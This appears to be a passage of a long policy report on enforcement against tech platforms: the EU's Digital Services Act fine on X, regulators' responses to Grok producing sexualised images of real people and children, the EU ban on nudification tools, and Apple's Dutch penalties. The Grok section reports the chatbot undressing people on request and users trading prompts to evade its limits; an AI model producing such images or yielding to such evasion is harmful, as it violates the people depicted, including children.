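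The new law's political support is less secure. *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the United States and Australia's opposition party say the law will lead to censorship of lawful speech, and that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. X's case took more than two and a half years from infringement notice to penalty, so a company that begins a similar fight in 2027 could still be in court when Australians vote. Taylor's promise gives such a company a reason to hold out, even though a repeal might not cancel penalties for earlier breaches.

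## The Digital Services Act decision against X

While X was disputing an A$610,500 notice in Australia, the European Commission was investigating it under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, more than 300 times the Australian sum. This was the first fine under the Act. X accused the Commission of bias and sued, but it also covered the fine on time and agreed to change its service.

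### The Commission's powers

Every online platform operating in the EU has duties under the DSA, such as acting on reports of illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there have extra duties, including assessing the risks their services create for society and keeping a public archive of the advertisements they show. The Commission enforces these extra duties itself, whereas Ireland's regulator would lead a GDPR case against X.

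An investigation usually starts with an information request. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer and can issue a formal decision to compel a reply. If users face an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures. A company can end the case by offering *commitments*, promises that the Commission makes legally binding without deciding whether the company broke the law.

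If the Commission finds a breach, it can order the company to stop and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that ignores the order faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The Commission's last resort is to have access to a platform temporarily restricted. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the law, confirmed in 2023 that it allows "temporary shutdowns", as Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee (2025) noted in a critical report. But the Commission must first exhaust its other powers, and a national court must then agree to the restriction. The breach must also be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. X's breaches fell far short of that threshold, so X was never at risk of losing its European users over them.

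### Two years to a decision

The Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023, and the extra duties applied from 28 August. X's risk assessment was due that day but arrived on 14 September, after the Commission had written to ask about the risks to elections. On 18 December the Commission opened formal proceedings, and on 12 July 2024 it sent X its preliminary findings so that the company could respond.

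The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) shows that X's deadline extensions account for only seven weeks of a case that lasted almost two years. X's lawyers complained about their access to the case file and obtained two extensions, which moved their deadline from 9 August to 26 September 2024. The Commission then took more than 14 months to reach a decision. When X asked in February 2025 what the Commission thought of its arguments, the Commission replied two days later that it was still investigating. X's reorganisation that spring led to another information request, which may have added to the delay.

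### The three breaches

The first breach concerned the blue checkmark. Twitter used to give it to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could pay for the badge, but X kept the design and the word "verified". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Paying subscribers' replies also appeared more prominently. The Commission concluded that the badge deceived people about which accounts were authentic.

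The second breach concerned the advertising archive. Users had to choose one country and one advertiser before searching, so they could not discover campaigns they didn't already know about. Every report took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty, because the search tool made the user's browser check for it 100 times at two-second intervals. A French research institute searched the archive for advertisements shown to a sample of users and found only 58% of them.

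X also failed to give researchers access to public data, to which the Act entitles those who study risks to society in the EU. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. Its terms also banned *scraping*, the automatic copying of public pages, which researchers need to check the data a platform gives them.

X replied that users knew what the badge now meant and that Twitter's old verification system had also been flawed. It argued that the law was vague, that no court had interpreted it and the Commission had issued no useful guidance. The Commission answered that a company must work out its duties under a new law from the day they apply, and that X had nearly two decades of experience in sharing data with researchers. It found that X had acted "intentionally or, at the very least, negligently", which left open whether X had meant to break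 the law.

### How the Commission set the fine

The Commission fined X €45 million over the badges, €35 million over the archive and €40 million over researchers' access. It considered the badge breach particularly serious because it harmed users directly. It also weighed X's large European audience and the length of the breaches, at least 27 months. It found no aggravating circumstances and reduced the fine because the law was new. The Commission gave no formula and did not state the size of the reduction, so other platforms can hardly predict their own fines from this one.

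X argued that the 6% cap applied only to the turnover of its Dublin subsidiary. The Commission followed EU competition law and applied it to "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk", and made Musk and two parent companies jointly liable. The Commission asked for the whole unit's turnover, but X supplied only that of its parent, X Holdings. Although the public copy omits the figure, the Commission said that the three fines together came to no more than 6% of it, so X Holdings' turnover in 2024 must have been at least €2 billion. At that minimum, the Commission could have fined X €120 million for *each* breach without counting Musk's other companies.

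Some critics thought the fine was too large and others thought it too small. X had argued that the Commission should impose no fine because the law was so new. Fabbri suggested that large platforms care less about such small fines than about having to reveal how they work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the fine "modest" and proportionate, according to *Elon Musk's X first to be fined under EU's Digital Service Act*.

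Comparing the fine with X's gain would settle the argument better, but the Commission listed ways X might have profited without estimating any of them. The badge fine was about €1.7 million for each month of the breach. If subscribers paid €8 a month, about 208,000 of them, or 0.2% of X's monthly users in the EU, would have covered that monthly amount. Subscriptions also included other features, so only part of that income came from the badge. The fine could therefore have been larger or smaller than X's gain.

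### Paying while appealing

X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, it denounced "a tortured interpretation of the obligations under the DSA" and alleged prosecutorial bias. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* reports that Musk and several X companies filed four lawsuits.

The challenge by X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, raises the most difficult legal questions. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company argues that a shareholder cannot count as the "provider" of a platform, that the Commission never properly notified it of the objections, and that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. The Commission did address its July 2024 findings to other parties, and X.AI Holdings appeared in the corporate structure only in 2025.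 If the court agrees, it could release X.AI Holdings and leave the fine on X's Dublin subsidiary intact.

The appeal did not suspend the fine. X had three months to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, with interest on late payment at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. X met the deadline in March 2026. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed payment, but also that X had either paid or provided a guarantee. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when asked which, the Commission replied that it was not in the habit of discussing its financial transactions with companies.

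This requirement makes defiance less profitable than in the earlier example. Once the Commission holds the money or a guarantee, X can avoid the fine only by winning in court. A long appeal also saves X much less, because it has either paid already or must maintain a guarantee. Meta and TikTok, which have appealed against far larger Irish fines, don't have to provide a payment or a guarantee during their appeals.

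Other companies would learn more from this case if the Commission were as open about payment as Ireland's DPC. Alaphilippe, who runs the research group EU DisinfoLab, complains that the Commission announced the X decision in a press release on a Friday afternoon and then refused to publish the text, partly because publication might discourage companies from cooperating. The US House Judiciary Committee released the text in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*.

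### The action plan

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the badges, and 90 working days to end that breach and submit a plan for the other two breaches. The table shows what X had done by July 2026.

| Breach | Fine | X's response |
|---|---|---|
| Paid badges | €45 million | Changed the label from "verified" to "premium" |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | Promised better search, faster results, more information and automated access |
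| Researchers' access | €40 million | Promised faster screening, free access and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data |

The threat of periodic penalties probably helped push X toward compliance. At 5% of X Holdings' daily turnover, X could have owed €274,000 or more for each day it ignored the orders, and the Act sets no limit on the total. At that rate, the penalties would have matched the fine after about 14 months. Ofcom's capped daily penalty gave 4chan no comparable reason to comply. X also has a subsidiary and tens of millions of users in the EU, so unlike Clearview it cannot simply ignore the Commission.

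The Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and researcher access on 15 July 2026, although the national regulators' joint board had concluded in June that it was insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission clarified several points in response and will monitor them. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an independent audit. By that deadline, the duties will have been in effect for more than three years and four months.

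X's promises solve only half of the problem for researchers, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They had compared the posts that users saw on Instagram and TikTok with those that the platforms' research tools supplied. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts, and TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 data fields that the platform sends to a browser. X has promised "appropriate" volumes of data, but nobody has defined the word, so X could approve every application and still withhold much of what users see. X could also use technical barriers to stop researchers from scraping, even though its terms will no longer forbid it.

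Bekavac and Palmieri therefore want the auditor to compare X's data with what appears on users' screens. They have reason to worry about a superficial audit, since X changed auditors after receiving a critical report on its risk assessments.

X's partial compliance is still a success for the Commission. X submitted remedies while it was suing, when it could have waited for a judgment, and its conduct looks more like a legal dispute than open defiance. But it changed little before the fine. The badge case also shows how narrow a remedy can be, because X still sells the same checkmark under a different name. The July plan does not cover the empirical question of whether the new name is enough to stop people from mistaking a paying subscriber for a verified account.

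Researchers could also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group, sued in the German courts and won access to X's data to study possible manipulation of Hungary's elections. Such lawsuits give a platform a reason to comply even when it thinks the Commission will hesitate to act.

### Platforms that settled

The Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising archive on the day it fined X. TikTok had received preliminary findings in May 2025 and offered commitments that, according to the Commission, met all its concerns. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reproduces the terms, which require TikTok to show each advertisement in full, including its links, and update the archive faster. If TikTok breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of turnover without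 proving the original breach.

Other cases ended similarly. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a TikTok Lite feature that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended it within days and later committed to withdrawing it from the EU permanently. The online marketplace AliExpress gave binding commitments in 2025, although the Commission kept part of its case open.

X and TikTok had been under the same archive duty for 27 months. X paid or provided security for €35 million over its archive, while TikTok settled and paid nothing. This gives other platforms a strong incentive to negotiate once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, but a weak one to comply before then. A company that thinks only about money could run a poor archive until it receives the findings and then promise to improve it.

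Settlements still benefit the Commission because they take effect without years of litigation and the Commission has a limited number of lawyers and engineers. It could keep settling cases and reduce companies' incentive to wait by accepting commitments only from those that come forward early.

### Pressure from Washington

The American campaign against the DSA began before the X decision. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded that the EU overhaul its technology rules if it wanted the 50% American tariff on steel reduced. After the decision, President Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks later, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), the State Department announced visa restrictions on five people, including Breton, who had left the Commission in 2024.

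The press learned in August 2026 that the US government had asked to join X's appeal (Crofts, 2026, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*). The US Department of Justice confirmed the request on 24 September in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The General Court must decide whether to allow the intervention. The request was the department's second move to intervene for a Musk company in three months, after a lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research announced in *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case* that a group of researchers had asked to support the Commission.

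The American objections concern free speech and jurisdiction. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) argues that the Commission controls enough online speech worldwide to suppress views that threaten its power, on subjects such as migration and COVID-19. The X decision is a poor example of this because it did not order X to remove any posts. The concern has a stronger basis in the Act's requirement that large platforms reduce risks to public debate and elections, which can put pressure on them to limit lawful posts. Breton gave critics further grounds in August 2024, when he wrote to Musk about those duties shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on X.

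*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That claim is hard to accept as applied to X itself, which has a company in Dublin and had about 95 million monthly users in the EU in early 2025. It is a more serious objection to holding Musk and the American parent companies liable, a question the court will have to consider anyway. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission was ready to defend its evidence in court. He also said the case would not affect trade talks.

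### Whether the pressure slowed enforcement

The Commission has not visibly retreated. It fined X despite the tariff demand, opened a separate investigation into X's chatbot Grok a month after the visa restrictions, and kept its orders in force. Some governments also supported it. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) backed the decision and called compliance "not optional but obligatory". Withdrawing the fine under a public threat would now be especially damaging, because every platform would learn that Washington could protect it.

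The slowness of the X case is weak evidence that American pressure worked, because the Commission seems to be slow with everyone. Its proceedings against TikTok, which drew no comparable campaign, took more than 21 months to reach a settlement, while those against X took less than 24 months to reach a full decision. The Commission's reluctance to publicise the fine fits an attempt to avoid provoking Washington, but it also fits its general habit of keeping investigations confidential.

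Any effect is more likely to appear in the part of the 2023 investigation that the Commission had still not completed by July 2026. That part covers X's handling of illegal content and risks to public debate, subjects much closer to what American officials call censorship. A decision on it would test the Commission's resolve more severely than fines for a misleading badge and a slow archive. The delay may have an ordinary explanation, since proving that a platform failed to control a risk to society takes more evidence than showing that an archive is slow.

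## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators who responded

Less than a month after the Commission fined X, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI, would undress people in photographs. xAI owned X at the time and now belongs to SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, X had given all its users tools to generate and edit images with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users did this to pictures of children too, and that some images showed children being physically harmed.

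### How many images there were

Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. From this it estimated that about three million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Those 23,000 are 0.5% of all the images posted, so the estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000.

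The Center's definition of "sexualised" matters more than its sampling error. It included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the 23,000 images may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The Center also did not examine what users had asked for, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. eSafety had ordered X to remove 65 posts after the Wakeley stabbing, but no regulator could deal with Grok's output by ordering the removal of individual posts.

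### Who acted, and how quickly

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, when the Center's sample begins.

| Authority | Power used | Date in 2026 | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal investigation | 2 January | 4 | Search of X's Paris offices on 3 February |
| Ofcom | Urgent questions, then a formal investigation | 5 and 12 January | 7 and 14 | Still open; narrowed in October |
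| eSafety | Questions to X; power to order images removed | Early January | About 10 | A new duty of care, passed in November, covers AI chatbots |
| European Commission | Order to keep documents, then a formal investigation | 8 and 26 January | 10 and 28 | Still open in December |
| Indonesia | Block on Grok | 10 January | 12 | Lifted on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok | 11 January | 13 | Lifted on 23 January |
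| California's attorney general | Investigation | 14 January | 16 | Letter demanding that xAI stop, 16 January |
| Virginia's and Oregon's attorneys general | Consumer protection lawsuits | 23 November | 329 | Pending |

The fastest authorities either had a case open already or used a power that required little proof. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since July 2025 and added Grok to that case. They told The Record that it concerned deepfakes "notably featuring minors". Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but if it is right, the company profited from the scandal.

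Indonesia was the first country to deny all access to Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Neither government waited for a finding that X had broken the law, so both could act within two weeks. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X told them about its new safeguards. Other companies could learn that a block may come quickly and that promises may be enough to end it.

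Ofcom moved quickly at first. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself, which X did, and opened its investigation on 12 January. It then sent legally binding information requests, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok from Ofcom-controlled accounts, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. But as of its last update, on 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it has narrowed the case to illegal content to progress faster, and that it is making no findings for now on X's duties to children.

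Ofcom (2026) had warned in February that such cases typically take months and that a fair process ensures decisions "stick". This caution is reasonable because X has challenged regulators over procedure in Brussels and Australia. It also means that nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not established anything it could penalise X for.

Ofcom also had no power over much of what Grok does. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography. It covers Grok's replies on X because other users see them. It generally does not cover an image that someone makes alone in the separate Grok app, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images.

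Data protection law has no such gap. On the day Ofcom explained its limits, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened an inquiry that month, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. If the Irish inquiry ends in a fine, X could suspend payment by appealing.

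On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order does not stop any conduct, but it preserves evidence that can show what a company knew. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so.

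The Commission has stronger options in this case than it had over X's badges and advertising archive, because child sexual abuse is far closer than misleading badges to the kind of harm that justifies interim measures or restricting access. The cap on fines, which is based on turnover, has probably risen too because X now belongs to the same corporate group as SpaceX, although X is still contesting in court whether the turnover of Musk's other companies counts.

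In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the return of any profits. The total would depend on what a court counts as one violation, but 10,000 wilful violations would cost $25 million.

Virginia's case relies heavily on what the companies said about their safeguards, including X's announcements in January, which the state calls "false, deceptive or misleading". A company that calms regulators with a public promise therefore faces a new legal risk if the promise is untrue. Indonesia and Malaysia could not penalise X in that way once they had unblocked Grok, though they could have blocked it again.

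### What X changed, and why

X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. By then Paris prosecutors were investigating, the Commission had ordered X to keep its documents, and Ofcom's deadline was about to expire. No country had yet blocked Grok, so the later blocks cannot have caused this change, although X may have feared them. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the restriction "not a solution". Virginia later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable".

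According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, X went further on 14 January and said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, or create such images, "in jurisdictions where such activity is illegal". *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, describes the change as a response to mounting pressure after Ofcom and California had opened inquiries. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in the same five days, and the British government was bringing in an offence of creating such images or asking for them. These events were so close together that their order cannot show which pressure mattered.

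X restricted Grok's sexualised images only in places where it faced legal risk, although public anger was worldwide. It had taken the same position over the Wakeley video, when it offered to obey Australian law only for users in Australia. This suggests that legal exposure influenced X more than criticism did. It does not show that enforcement caused the restriction, because a company that simply wanted to obey each country's laws would have written the same rule.

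The clearest case of a regulator prompting a change is a smaller one. Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X. After Ofcom raised this with the company, X made what the regulator called "immediate changes". X fixed the specific defect Ofcom had identified, so there is little doubt about what prompted the fix. It was probably cheap, however, and Ofcom says the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

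X's changes did not end the problem. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented. Virginia alleges that users could still make them in the separate app and on Grok's website, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for evading the limits. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

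Partial fixes can also protect a company from the harshest sanction. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the breach continues, so each change X makes lets it argue again that the breach is over. In October Griffiths told the House of Lords committee that the court process doesn't allow particularly speedy action, and suggested giving Ofcom the power to order interim steps itself in urgent cases. With that power in January, Ofcom could have tried to restrict the image tools while it investigated, instead of leaving X to decide how far to restrict them.

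Clubic also reports that SpaceX, in its filing for a stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, nearly four times the Commission's fine on X. Companies rarely disclose what they think their conduct may cost them. The sum probably includes private lawsuits, so it does not show how seriously SpaceX takes any one regulator.

### The company's account

X blamed users from the start. In early January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July xAI sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man, over child sexual abuse material he had allegedly made with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company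 was then being sued by plaintiffs who argued that it was responsible.

Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Musk also accused Grok's critics of wanting an "excuse for censorship". He said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok was meant to obey the law wherever it operated. His statement does not directly contradict the Center's estimate, which also covered children in swimwear or underwear. After Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company told the Associated Press that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok. It said it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

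Part of this defence is sound. People who ask for such images are often committing a crime, and determined users can get round any image generator's safeguards. Free speech is a weaker argument here than it was in the Wakeley case, because many countries outlaw sexual deepfakes of real people and almost none protect images of child abuse. The remedy still raises a fair concern, because blocking a whole chatbot or social network silences a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom gave this as one reason for rarely seeking such orders.

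The defence is weakest on product design. Virginia says that most major developers prevent their products from making sexualised images at all, and that xAI chose not to. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. If those figures are even roughly right, the company could have foreseen what the "bad actors" would do.

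X answered Ofcom on time, announced changes within about two weeks and did not publicly refuse an order over Grok, so its conduct was not open defiance. Each concession solved only part of the problem. The paywall left paying users free to continue, and the January restriction did not cover countries without a relevant law. X still learned a good deal about regulators' resolve, because in the months that followed none had penalised it for not going further.

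### Risk reports that never mentioned Grok

Fines and blocks come after the harm, but the Digital Services Act is also supposed to prevent it by requiring the largest platforms to identify the risks of their own services each year and reduce them. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform.

Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok because X might argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle concluded that Grok is offered in three variants, and reads the Act as covering it either as part of X's own service or as one of its "related systems", so X should have assessed it. The Act also requires a platform to assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks, so this duty applies even if an annual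 report could not have foreseen a feature launched in December. The Commission is asking about this special report.

Vergnolle also criticises how X assessed the risks it did include. X's reports treated protecting minors mostly as checking ages and limiting children's access. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", reasoning that X's controls were managing it. That rating depends on the controls working, and it is of little use for judging a tool that can create the material if X never asked whether its controls would catch the tool's output.

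The Grok case therefore tests self-assessment as well as penalties. If a company may decide which products its report covers, it can leave out the riskiest one, and a regulator that relies on such reports may learn of the danger only when the public does. Fixing that would require penalising the omission itself, not just raising fines for harmful images. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define clearly what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot exclude integrated services at will.

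Vergnolle's study has not yet appeared in full, and neither the Commission nor a court has endorsed its reading of the law. Still, its central finding is easy to check because the reports are public. The facts also favour the Commission more than in most cases about risk. To show that a platform failed to control disinformation, the Commission must argue about what is false and who was harmed, whereas almost nobody disputes that images of child abuse are illegal. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve on contested subjects if they cannot secure "meaningful enforcement" here.

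### The ban on nudification tools

While the Commission investigated Grok, the EU passed a new law banning sexual deepfakes. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 without such a ban. Governments and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026, after the Grok scandal. It has applied since 2 December, 338 days after the Center's sample begins. By then the Commission had not reached a decision on Grok under existing law.

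According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the ban covers marketing or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It also covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such content, or if its design makes that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" technical measures against it. Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose.

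*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Digital Services Act already allows 6%, so the ban hardly changes the maximum fine X could face. Its main advantages are that regulators can act against the tool without showing that its images spread on a platform, and that it covers standalone apps, which Ofcom could not regulate. National authorities enforce the ban in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office alone is responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, and for those whose developer also made the underlying model. Grok appears to meet both conditions, so one office would handle it on X and in its own app.

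Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, argues that victims used to have to seek a remedy after finding an image of themselves, and that the EU is now "stopping it at source". Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Vergnolle has the stronger case on Grok, since the Commission could already order interim measures and enforce X's duty to assess risks. McNamara's argument is stronger for small services that exist only to undress people in images, because the Digital Services Act's extra duties apply only to much larger ones.

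Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. None of ten sites tested with an AI-generated photo rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Many rely on users ticking a box to say they have consent.

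One morning is too soon to judge the enforcement of any law. The test also does not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the photo did not exist. Using a real person's photo without consent would have meant doing what the law forbids. Regulators will face the same difficulty, so Mantzarlis suggests either giving them full access to how the sites process uploads or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with donated photos.

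Many of the sites may turn out to be as hard to fine as Clearview or 4chan, but they depend on companies that are easier to fine. Mantzarlis found that they use services from Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, and that one had advertised on Meta. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the day the ban began, the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading. All three have offices, revenue and users in the EU, so they have much more to lose than the sites by ignoring the demand.

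## Weekly penalties for Apple and the blocking of X in Brazil

Apple, one of the companies that the Commission questioned about nudification apps, had already refused to comply with another regulator until its penalties reached their maximum. In early 2022 it owed the Dutch competition authority €5 million for each week that it kept certain conditions for dating apps, up to €50 million. In 2024 X defied Brazil's Supreme Court and lost access to its users there for 39 days before it gave in. Both companies lost more the longer they refused, but only Apple knew the maximum in advance.

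### Apple's ten weeks

Apple made dating apps on the iPhone take payments through its own system and banned them from mentioning other ways to pay. It also took a commission of 30%, or 15% from smaller companies. On 24 August 2021 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) found that all three conditions abused Apple's dominant position. If Apple didn't change them within two months, it would owe €10 million a week, up to €100 million.

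Apple asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the order, and ACM agreed not to collect any penalties until the judge had ruled. The judge ruled on 24 December. According to ACM's later decision on Apple's objections, *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt op de bezwaren van Apple* (2023), the judge suspended the part of the order about the commission because ACM had not yet shown that the price was unreasonable for what Apple provided. The judge also halved the weekly penalty and the maximum, and gave Apple until 15 January 2022 to comply with the rest.

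| ACM's response | Apple's latest offer | ACM's assessment | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Dating apps could express "interest" in using another payment system | Nothing had changed yet, and apps seemingly had to choose between another system and a link to outside payment | €5 million |
| 14 February | Other payment systems, but only in a separate app for the Netherlands | An unreasonable cost for developers, whose customers would have to switch apps | €20 million |
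| 28 March | Revised proposal, sent on 27 March | Undecided; ACM would consult the industry | €50 million |
| 11 June | Further changes | Accepted | €50 million |

Apple maintained that its February terms complied. The order covered only the Dutch App Store, so Apple wanted developers to use a separate app there, to stop them from using other payment systems elsewhere. This was a reasonable concern, since Apple had no duty to change its terms in other countries. Apple also said that the extra cost to developers was negligible.

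Apple's position was much weaker on another point. On 24 January, ACM said that a dating app must be able to both offer its own payment system and link to outside payment. Two weeks later, Apple's new terms still made developers choose one. Apple argued that offering both would confuse customers and that the order did not require it, but ACM had just publicly rejected that condition.

### Why the weekly penalty did so little

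Apple's revenue was $83.4 billion in a recent quarter, according to TechYes' *Apple hit with weekly €5M fines in Dutch dating app dispute*. At that rate it earned the weekly penalty in about nine minutes and the full €50 million in an hour and a half.

The deterrence condition, however, compares the penalty with the gain from the breach, and by that test €5 million a week was not small. To match it, Apple would have had to make €260 million a year from its Dutch dating-app rules. At a 30% commission, that would take about €870 million in annual spending on dating apps, or nearly €50 for every person in the Netherlands. Even if Apple thought the penalty had only a 50% chance of surviving its appeal, the spending needed would be about €25 a person. Apple's actual gain was probably far smaller, because the judge had let it keep charging a commission.

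Apple therefore probably lost money on the Dutch market by holding out, so either it sincerely believed that it had complied or it had more at stake elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Dutch ACM orders Apple to amend its terms for dating apps* noted that other app providers might be in a similar position. If Apple gave way quickly over dating apps, it could expect demands from developers of other apps and from regulators in other countries, which would put it in the chain store's position. Holding out would have paid for itself if it preserved 0.07% of one quarter's worldwide revenue.

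The timing also suggests that the weekly penalty put little pressure on Apple. Apple sent its revised proposal on Sunday 27 March, the day after the tenth week ended. Conceding earlier would have saved it €5 million a week, but by that Sunday another week of delay would have added no penalty. Apple still faced the prospect of a new order, and on 28 March ACM warned that the penalties might be higher next time.

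Eleven more weeks passed before ACM accepted Apple's terms. Without the maximum penalty, those weeks would have cost Apple another €55 million. The Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group for developers, said ACM had rejected an offer Apple made after the first ten weeks because it put unnecessary obstacles in developers' way. Apple eventually dropped its demand for a separate app. According to MacRumors' *Dutch Regulator Now Happy With Apple's Rules Surrounding Dating Apps* (2022), Apple said the final changes were not in the best interest of users' privacy or data security and that it would continue its appeal.

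### The commission that Apple still charges

Apple's appeal did not delay collection, although an appeal in Ireland would have. Two days after accepting the new terms, ACM decided to collect the €50 million plus €234,247 in interest. On 16 June 2025 the Rotterdam court upheld almost all of ACM's original decision and ruled that Apple would not get the money back.

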